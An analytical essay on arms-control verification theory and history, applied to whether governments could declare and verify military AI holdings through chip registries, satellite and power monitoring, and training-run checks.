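Here *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B, and *δ* is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future payoffs. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, given that A will see the weapon once it is finished. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

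Inspections raise *τ*, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy. But A must not learn so much from them that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Agreements fail when inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal that much. If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that worked, however tempting the weapon.

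### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a state gains 10 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 40 if it is caught. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating brings an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*. This falls to zero when *p* is 10/(10 + 40), so the probability of detection must reach 20 percent to remove the incentive to cheat.

Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to the state, and the harm from exposure is 10 times the share of its sites and records that inspectors can see. The harm reaches 5 at 50 percent access, so the state will accept no more than that.

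| Situation | Detection needed | Access needed | Exposure cost | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection equals access | 20% | 20% | 2 | Yes |
| Detection is a quarter of access | 20% | 80% | 8 | No |
| Detection is a quarter of access, but satellites have their own 10% chance | 20% | 44% | 4.4 | Yes |
| Detection equals access, but being caught costs only 5 | 67% | 67% | 6.7 | No |

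In the second row, the items are hard to recognise, so inspectors need to see much more to have the same chance of catching a cheat. Even modest help from satellites makes a deal possible again, because inspectors have less to do. The last row shows the result if violators expect a mild punishment.

The example is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model because it treats the harm from exposure as fixed. In the model, the harm depends on what the other side could do with the information, so the same inspection is more dangerous when the inspectors' government is planning an attack.

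### Iraq, battleships and a factory gate

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of arms competition that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. One is Iraq after the Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. Inspectors needed access to his Special Security Office because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also ran his bodyguard. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Almost all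 the visits that Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to sites tied to his security.

They conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Iraq might well have accepted them, but it is less clear that this would have prevented the war, because by their own account Washington was trying to remove Saddam as well as disarm him.

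Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Limits on aircraft would have been harder to verify, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain would not let them in. A state can have as much reason to hide weakness as strength, and Britain did not want anyone to know that it had allowed its stocks of war material to run dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

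The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. One Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. According to an online appendix by Coe and Vaynman, American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed container. Inspectors could tell which missile was inside and learned little else about it.

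The Soviet side of the INF negotiations also points to a weakness in the theory. In August 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev told the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, and would "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the leaders had realised the military risk was small. But Soviet bases were much the same in 1986 as in 1983. A sceptic could say that Gorbachev wanted a treaty and so decided the risk was acceptable. If researchers infer the risk of exposure from what governments agreed to, no case could disprove the theory.

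### Can an observer tell what a technology is for?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) avoid some of this difficulty by starting with the technology instead of the government's opinion of the risk. Almost every military technology has a civilian version, and they assess each technology on two dimensions. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. This depends on how the two versions look, how states develop and deploy them, and how fast a civilian version can be converted. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to learn about things the agreement does not cover.

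Their data set contains 24 technologies. Some changed over time and appear twice, which gives 29 episodes. Counting the agreements they list in each group produces this pattern:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | 2 episodes, agreements in both | 6 episodes, agreements in 3 |
| Wide use | 16 episodes, agreements in all, though victors imposed 3 of them | 5 episodes, an agreement in 1 |

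States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the military version was easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was not. How widely a weapon was used seems to have affected how states checked compliance more than whether they agreed. In eight cases involving widely used but recognisable weapons, they relied entirely on their own intelligence, without inspectors. In others they restricted inspections, as in the CFE Treaty.

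Anti-satellite weapons belong to the group with the worst record, and Vaynman and Volpe place military AI in the same group. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information revealed by inspections of space systems could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed, although the same governments agreed on elaborate inspections of missiles.

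Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. But they did the scoring themselves, and some of their choices affect the result. They rate both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as hard to distinguish, with narrow military but wide civilian use. Yet they put chemical weapons in the narrow-use group, where they expect intrusive inspections, and biological weapons in the wide-use group, where they expect failure. Those predictions fit the treaties, since the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has none. If both belonged in the narrow-use group, the biological treaty would be evidence against the theory.

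### Do governments want an agreement at all?

Both theories assume that the rivals would like a deal if they could check it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that researchers should first ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate. Others think governments use arms control for more than saving money. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, counts gaining an advantage over the other side among the main purposes, along with disarmament and stability. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees the Cold War agreements as part of a joint effort by Washington and Moscow to prevent war and contain challenges to their dominance.

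Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and so should prefer a favourable agreement to an arms race. This assumes that the weaker side will concede in advance what it expects to lose, which governments seldom do. Still, these accounts are compatible with an explanation based on monitoring. Cameron and Maurer help explain why two governments wanted to limit missiles, while the need to check the limit without revealing too much helps explain why it did not cover stored warheads.

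The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) raises the more damaging objection that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process, and argues that hostile states will not give up weapons they consider essential to their goals. If that is right, better detection achieves little, as in the last row of the illustration. American responses have had mixed results, working when Moscow still wanted something that only Washington could provide. In 1991 the United States refused to ratify the CFE Treaty until Moscow counted the units it had tried to exempt, and Moscow gave way. When the United States withheld its own New START data in 2023, Russia did not resume sending any.

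### A limit without its own data

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by comparison, had almost no data exchange of its own. Its limit of 2,200 deployed warheads was due to apply from 31 December 2012. President George W. Bush had at first thought a handshake would be enough. Russia wanted a treaty with definitions, counting rules and verification like START I's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011). Russia got a legally binding document, but the United States kept the counting rules out.

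The United States had a practical reason to do so. It planned not to count weapons that could be carried by submarines in overhaul or by bombers assigned to conventional missions. If all of these had counted, its planned force would have come to nearly 4,000 warheads, far above the limit, so whether it complied depended on the definition.

American negotiators suggested more detailed exchanges of information and extra visits, but the treaty included neither. A declaration issued on the day of signature said that START I's provisions would "provide the foundation" for confidence in the reductions, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)* records. Those provisions were poorly suited to this, because START I's inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than the fixed number of warheads for its type. They might not have discovered how many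 fewer it carried, which was the information needed to check reductions under the new treaty.

START I expired in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. For the next 14 months, until New START took effect, the United States and Russia had no agreed data for checking compliance with the Moscow Treaty's warhead limits. Neither accused the other of using the gap to cheat, and official accounts say both carried out the treaty smoothly. The treaty's standing commission was meant to meet at least twice a year, but the two sides skipped some consultations because they had little to discuss.

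The Moscow Treaty is weak evidence that data exchanges are unnecessary, because New START replaced it in February 2011, almost two years before the limit would have applied, so neither country ever had to prove that it was below 2,200. Both had also already planned to cut their forces, and the Bush administration defended the lack of verification by citing improved relations with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. Two governments on good terms can agree on a limit without exchanging data about it. The United States and Russia went back to a detailed exchange as their relations worsened.

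### Scoring the exchanges

The table rates each exchange on the seven conditions. The ratings are judgements, and reasonable readers could disagree with several. Insulation is the hardest to rate, because marking an exchange down for collapsing in a crisis would be circular. The insulation ratings in the last column therefore depend only on whether the parties gave the exchange a separate technical channel and kept other demands out of it in ordinary times.

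| Exchange | Countable | Checkable | Safe to reveal | Reciprocal | Useful | Restricted audience | Insulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| START I | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Moscow Treaty, using START I data | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
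| CFE Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Vienna Document | Yes | Partly | In peacetime | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| UN Register | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UN spending report | No | No | Mostly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Wyoming chemical exchange | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Biological weapons forms | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

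Rivals seem to need items they can count and check before they will trust each other's figures, since no exchange succeeded without meeting both conditions. The four that did well on accuracy and usefulness, the INF Treaty, START I, New START and CFE, all met them. Iraq's unchecked claim to have destroyed its biological weapons was apparently true, but nobody could rely on it.

States also seem to need declaration to be safe, although they have accepted some risk. START I kept that risk low by making an exception for mobile missiles in a crisis. The Vienna Document had no comparable exception, and both Russia and Ukraine stopped sending data during their war.

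Restricting the audience helps but isn't necessary, since the INF Treaty worked even though its data were public. It helps mainly by making data safer to reveal. Coe and Vaynman suggest another way to do this, using an independent inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. But the state has to trust the inspector, and Iraq had good reason not to after the CIA's use of the inspection teams.

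Reciprocity is unnecessary if one side can impose its terms, as the victors did on Germany in 1919 and on Iraq in 1991. States that can refuse seem to need some balance, but their obligations need not be equal in every detail. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the Soviet Union had more missiles to declare and destroy than the United States did.

The usefulness of an exchange seems to affect how long governments keep reporting more than whether they join. The UN Register attracted 126 states even though it wasn't tied to any arms limit, but many of them later stopped reporting.

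None of the exchanges was fully insulated from political conflict. START I and New START had very similar channels for sending data and handling complaints, but only New START broke down. The difference was the war in Ukraine, and no technical commission could have shielded the treaty from it. The 1988 agreement on missile launch notices has survived the same war, probably because neither government would gain much by stopping the notices. This suggests that an exchange's survival depends more on what is shared than on the procedures for sharing it, although one surviving agreement is weak evidence.

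### Too few cases, and perhaps the wrong ones

The table's ten cases make it hard to separate the effects of seven conditions, which could combine in 128 ways even if each were only present or absent. The conditions also tend to appear together. Nor are the cases independent, since the same two governments ran most of the nuclear exchanges and New START's negotiators copied much of START I. Vaynman and Volpe have more cases, but their data cover whether states agreed to limit a technology, not whether declarations were true.

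A bigger problem is that governments may declare mainly what satellites have already shown. If so, the successful exchanges would all involve items that are easy to check, but the declarations themselves might have achieved little, and declaration might not work for items that are better hidden.

The 1972 SALT I agreement is the clearest example. In 1964 the United States had proposed freezing the number of missiles, with inspectors to check, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s it had better satellites, which could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside. The negotiators then switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, as Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix, because they could already see the launchers.

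Vaynman and Volpe give less credit to the satellites. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so analysts could not tell them apart in photographs. Later in the decade the Soviet Union moved its missiles into silos, while space rockets stayed on large launch pads, and by 1971 analysts could easily distinguish them. The 1964 freeze proposal may also have failed for a simpler reason, which is that it would have left the Soviet Union far behind. All three changes probably helped, but on either theory the limit applied to what could be seen.

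One way to test for this bias is to look at declarations of things that satellites could not show. New START revealed the number of warheads on each missile at an inspected base, the INF Treaty covered mobile missiles that could move at night, and START I required the exchange of test data. In each case, the declaration gave the other side information it could not have obtained reliably on its own.

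Failed negotiations, which a list of signed treaties leaves out, are another test of the view that rivals struggle to limit what they cannot check. The talks on aircraft between the wars, the proposed 1964 freeze and the anti-satellite talks all fit that view. But no list of failures is complete, because governments seldom propose what they expect the other side to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe also left out components such as microprocessors, because they thought states had had little to gain from limiting them. No treaty limits these components, so including them would have made the theory look stronger.

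In the successful declarations of hidden things, the other side also already knew where to look. The warheads were on missiles in known silos and submarines, and the test data came from launches that the other side could watch. The same was true of civilian nuclear power. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often find another country's nuclear facilities themselves, but usually needed inspections to tell what went on inside. Countries accepted inspectors at those sites, partly because a reactor reveals little about a country's armed forces. In the chemical and biological exchanges, by contrast, governments were asked to declare stocks and laboratories that their rivals might not know existed, and the most important declarations were incomplete or false.

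## Could classified AI holdings be counted and checked?

Two studies from spring 2023 examined how governments could check compliance with AI rules. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared AI treaties with nuclear arms control and expected the two to share several problems, including how to check nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring the specialised chips that companies use to train large AI models. Both considered AI rules in general. A classified programme is harder to check because the government that wants to keep it secret also has authority over its buildings, its electricity supply and what its staff may say.

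### What could a declaration list?

| Item | Unit of count | When a declaration goes out of date | Can a government hide a copy? | Can observers tell military from civilian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | One chip, adjusted for speed | With each large delivery | It can divert a chip but not copy one | No, both use the same chips |
| Data centres | One site, with its power and chips | Within months, as owners replace chips | Small sites, yes | Sometimes, from the location or guards |
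| Large training runs | Number of arithmetic operations | When a run starts or ends | Yes, unless someone monitors the chips | Rarely |
| Trained models | One version of a file | Within hours | Yes, easily | Rarely, since one model can serve both |
| AI in fielded weapons | One weapon with one version of its software | At the next software update | The software, yes | The weapon is plainly military, but its degree of autonomy may not show |

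Chips are the easiest of these to count, but they differ in speed, so researchers convert them into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, according to its *FAQ*. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Rivals would have to agree on a rule like this before they could compare totals, and peak speed may not reflect how well a chip performs in practice.

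A list of data centres would need to include more than addresses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips, running on 237 megawatts (MW). It projects the equivalent of 904,000 chips on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The site's power would rise by two-thirds while its computing capacity more than quadrupled.

A training run is an event, more like a missile test than a missile. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Meta reported 54 days of that work on 16,384 H100s. A rival can intercept data from a missile test, but a training run happens inside a building and produces a file.

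Anyone with access to that file can copy it. Llama 3.1-405B contains 405 billion numbers, which at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes and fit on a single drive. Two ordinary AI servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a government could run a secret copy on them. Engineers can also alter a model with a little more training, so it is unclear how many models a government should declare.

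The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes model registries and digital fingerprints among the possible remedies. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's file. It could show that a model was the one a government had declared, but not that the government had no others.

Officials could count armed drones the way they count tanks for the Vienna Document. But two drones that look identical may run different software, and a crew could change that software after inspectors leave. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think rules on computing in data centres are unverifiable today but could become verifiable with the same effort.

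### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry would record each advanced chip at the factory and track it to a data centre, much as New START's unique identifiers let each side track a missile. The industry is concentrated enough to make this practical. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that three companies make the special memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

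No international registry of AI chips exists, but manufacturers have sales records, and American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments, as OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports. The nearest public equivalent to a registry is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. In April 2026 Epoch AI found a simple mistake of about that size. It had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from another category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, according to its *Changelog*.

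Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Some of the evidence comes from comparing two countries' trade records, as the UN Register does with arms sales. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

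Outsiders have only a rough idea of what a true Chinese declaration would contain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply, including chips abroad that Chinese users access remotely, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analysis, which starts from demand, gives a minimum of about 558,000 and reaches 2.8 million only by assuming that the chips are busy a fifth of the time. If Beijing declared 2 million or 4 million, outsiders could not confidently call either figure false. By contrast, Washington already had the information on Soviet missiles when Moscow signed its totals in 1979.

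The problem is growing as China makes more of its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Nvidia's sales records do not cover Huawei's output.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for chips already in use. But many of the records of these purchases belong to companies under the authority of the government that wants to hide its holdings, so a rival would need that government's help to see them.

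Chips could also report where they are. In one proposal Rahman describes, a chip answers a coded challenge from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds of the challenge must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Rahman argues that if enough chips had this feature, the authorities could find scattered secret sites, or at least notice that many chips had stopped responding. However, classified computers are normally kept off the public internet. Their chips would not respond even if the government had declared them honestly, and only a visit could confirm where they were.

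### What satellites and power meters show

Analysts recognise large AI data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That many chips need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. The cooling plant for 1,000 chips looks like one at a hotel or hospital. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

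In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The largest sites are also visible long before they open. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

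Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and use it day and night. Most businesses use far less at night, so such a load stands out on its own meter. In a precedent from British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared readings from power lines and meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that their sites used about 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility cut annual theft by more than 80 percent.

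A cluster that draws its power through a factory's meter is harder to spot, so inspectors would have to search for it. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each conceal 16 chips. A secret project spread over 131 of them could perform 10^26 operations in two years. Inspectors choosing sites at random would need to make about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in that time, assuming they recognise a cluster whenever they visit it. American safety regulators carry out about 30,000 workplace inspections a year, so a government could manage this many visits at home, but New START allowed each side only 18 inspections a year on the other's territory.

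Parshall's method also assumes that inspectors can trust the grid readings, but a foreign government would be getting them from the state it suspected. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid, and a military programme might well use such sites.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site fairly easily. Suppose a data centre has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and the declaration omits 1 percent of the servers. An inspector who reads the serial numbers on 300 servers chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was omitted.

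It is harder to check what the chips are computing. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms inspections rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI system might do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The table gives their assessment, updated with 2026 work on power meters.

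| Layer | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions are common; versions that rivals could trust are not ready | The chip's maker may have built in a way around them |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Not yet built for this purpose | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other external sensors | Meters exist; researchers have tested the analysis in simulation | They measure activity, not its purpose |
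| Whistleblower programmes | Could start now | Staff may be loyal to the project |
| Interviews with staff | Could start now | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | In use | A government may be unable to show others its evidence |

Shavit proposes a way for an inspector to confirm a declared training run. During the run, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer also records the data and settings. Later, a computer that the inspector trusts repeats a short stretch of training, starting from one snapshot. If the result matches the next snapshot, the record is probably true. Baker and colleagues note that this still requires secure computers that both governments trust, and tests for data designed to fool the check. The method also would not reveal anything about chips that were never in the registry.

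Metering a data centre's power use requires less cooperation. Training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication between chips, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this pattern in readings from a meter outside a data centre. When the operator did not try to hide training, the program detected at least 96 percent of runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

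The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step, concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings. Over a full day, the program still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, training this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. However, all the power data were modelled rather than measured in a real data centre. The meter responds to any work with a similar rhythm, and it cannot distinguish a model for targeting missiles from one for translating documents.

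Harack and colleagues describe a fuller system, with checking devices in each data centre and a jointly verified data centre where both sides could run confidential tests. They think governments could have it working within a few years with serious effort.

### How large could a secret cluster be?

Suppose a government fills a single building with H100s and trains a model there in secret. Parshall assumes that each chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that reduced speed by the number of chips and the seconds available gives the total number of operations in the training run. The table compares this total with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. The costs use Rahman's prices, about $50,000 per chip including servers and networking.

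| H100s | Power | Hardware cost | Operations in a year | Time to match GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1–2 MW | $50 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 10–16 MW | $500 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 14 weeks |
| 50,000 | 75–100 MW | $2.5 billion | 1.2 × 10^27 | 19 days |
| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | $5 billion | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10 days |

The power figures for the two larger clusters are based on Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place, mainly because large clusters need constant repairs. Meta's Llama training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. An underground site or a disguised factory would be more practical, but its technicians would be potential witnesses.

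Hiding a large cluster of AI chips at an industrial site requires a site that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall finds only about fifty in the United States where 20,000 H100s would draw no more than a fifth of the site's normal load. Most are well-documented plants such as refineries and steel mills, so investigators would have a short list to start from.

Purchases leave traces too. The two largest alleged diversions in Epoch AI's smuggling study involved about 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, and both were discovered, though only after many of the chips had gone. A purchase of 10,000 would be far smaller, at 0.05 percent of the world's stock. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Even a search that thorough would miss about 300,000, enough for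 a large cluster.

Satellites would probably reveal an undisguised cluster of about 10,000 chips, but a government that disguised the site well might hide several tens of thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. With 50,000 chips, a government could perform about 19 times as many operations in a year as GPT-5's training took. The government would still be far behind the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 50 times as many.

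A government could also divide the work among many small sites, each training its own copy of the model and exchanging updates over the internet. Rahman estimates that 10^26 operations would take 4,706 sites with 16 chips each and $3.8 billion of hardware. Parshall, using a modified version of the simulator Rahman used and assuming connections ten times as fast, estimates 298 sites under the same limits on chips and memory. Neither estimate has been tested at this scale. The largest published distributed run used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 0.5% as many. Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic a poor way to find such a network, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on memory in unregistered clusters.

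### Can chips play the part that missiles played?

Harack and colleagues prefer to count chips because governments can control physical objects more easily than data or algorithms. Advanced chips, like long-range missiles, also come from a few known factories, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. SALT I set a precedent by limiting the launchers that satellites could count. A declaration of large data centres and their chips could likewise focus on what observers can see, and a rival could tolerate a few undeclared chips, just as it could tolerate a few undeclared warheads.

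Smuggling weakens this case but does not defeat it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock, a tolerable error in a world total. But that estimate equals about a third of China's stock, which would be a very large error in a declaration by China.

Improving technology is a more serious problem, because the amount of computing needed for a given result keeps falling. Rahman uses an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so after two years a developer needs only a ninth as much computing. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha also implies 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt by 2028. If both trends continue, a site with the same power will be able to do about 25 times as much useful training two years from now. A hidden cluster that was harmless when the parties agreed on a threshold might therefore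 soon stop being harmless.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. The paper concludes that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. That would undermine satellite monitoring first. A registry would be less affected, because distributed training generally takes more chips.

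Even if the registry listed every chip, it would not show which rented chips a military was using. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. For Omaha, Epoch AI can identify the owner and estimate the number of chips, but it lists the user as "speculative". A defence ministry could truthfully declare the few chips it owns while doing most of its classified work in commercial data centres. It could also split a job among several cloud companies so that none saw the whole. If the declaration had to include rented chips, it would cover much of the commercial industry, and the military share could change from hour to hour.

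A count of chips also does not show which models a government has. Anyone can download Llama 3.1-405B, and a defence ministry that adapted it for military use would benefit from the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used to train it, without needing a large cluster of its own.

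## Would governments accept the exposure of declaring military AI?

Even if inspectors could count every AI chip at a site, a government would still have to tell them the site existed. By December 2026, no government had agreed to give a rival a list of its military AI holdings. The United States and China had promised to warn each other about AI incidents, and many other states had signed principles on the responsible use of military AI. None of these promises required a count of chips, data centres, models or weapons.

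Governments have good reasons to keep some facts about their military AI secret, but not all of them.

### What a rival could do with the information

The United States has 14 nuclear missile submarines, and under New START it told Russia how many missiles and warheads they carried. Russia could not use those figures to find a submarine at sea. A recording of a submarine's noise would have helped much more, but the treaty did not require one.

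A weakness in an AI system can be as sensitive as that recording. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around it. Then eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. An enemy who knew that it had been trained only on people walking would have known to approach it in some other way.

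Such weaknesses can be hard to repair. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit mistakes by KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, and people could learn its method and beat KataGo unaided. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three repairs, and newly trained attackers overcame all of them. Every weapon that runs the same model shares its faults, so one description could help an enemy against all of those weapons.

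The table gives a rough ranking of what a state might declare. The ratings are judgements.

| Declaration | What a rival could learn | Exposure cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large data centres | Little that satellites do not show | Low |
| National total of computing capacity | How far ahead or behind the state is | Low for a leader, higher for a state that is behind |
| Warning of an accident involving a model | That the model can fail, and perhaps how | Moderate |
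| Testing methods | Which faults the tests might miss | Moderate |
| Locations of small classified sites | Targets for spies, hackers or missiles | High |
| Training methods | How to build a similar model | High |
| Test results | Which faults to exploit | Very high |
| Model weights | The model itself | Very high |
| Intended missions and targets | What the state plans to do in a war | Very high |

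A model's weights are unlike anything in the START exchanges because anyone who copies them has the model, whereas a Russian inspector who saw an American missile could not take it away.

Declaring even a national total could harm a state that is behind. A true Chinese declaration would replace ChinaTalk's wide range of estimates with one figure and let Washington see how well its export controls were working. If the declaration included serial numbers, American investigators could trace smuggled chips to the dealers who sold them. Britain refused inspections between the world wars for a similar reason.

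China would also know that American intelligence agencies could use its declaration to decide where to look next. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It directs those agencies to give priority to collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, from chips and data centres to models and their uses.

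### Equal disclosure between unequal powers

The same memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". A government with that aim can still exchange data, as the United States did when it sought an advantage over the Soviet Union. But it will try to avoid disclosures that help a rival catch up, and the rival will try to hide how far behind it is.

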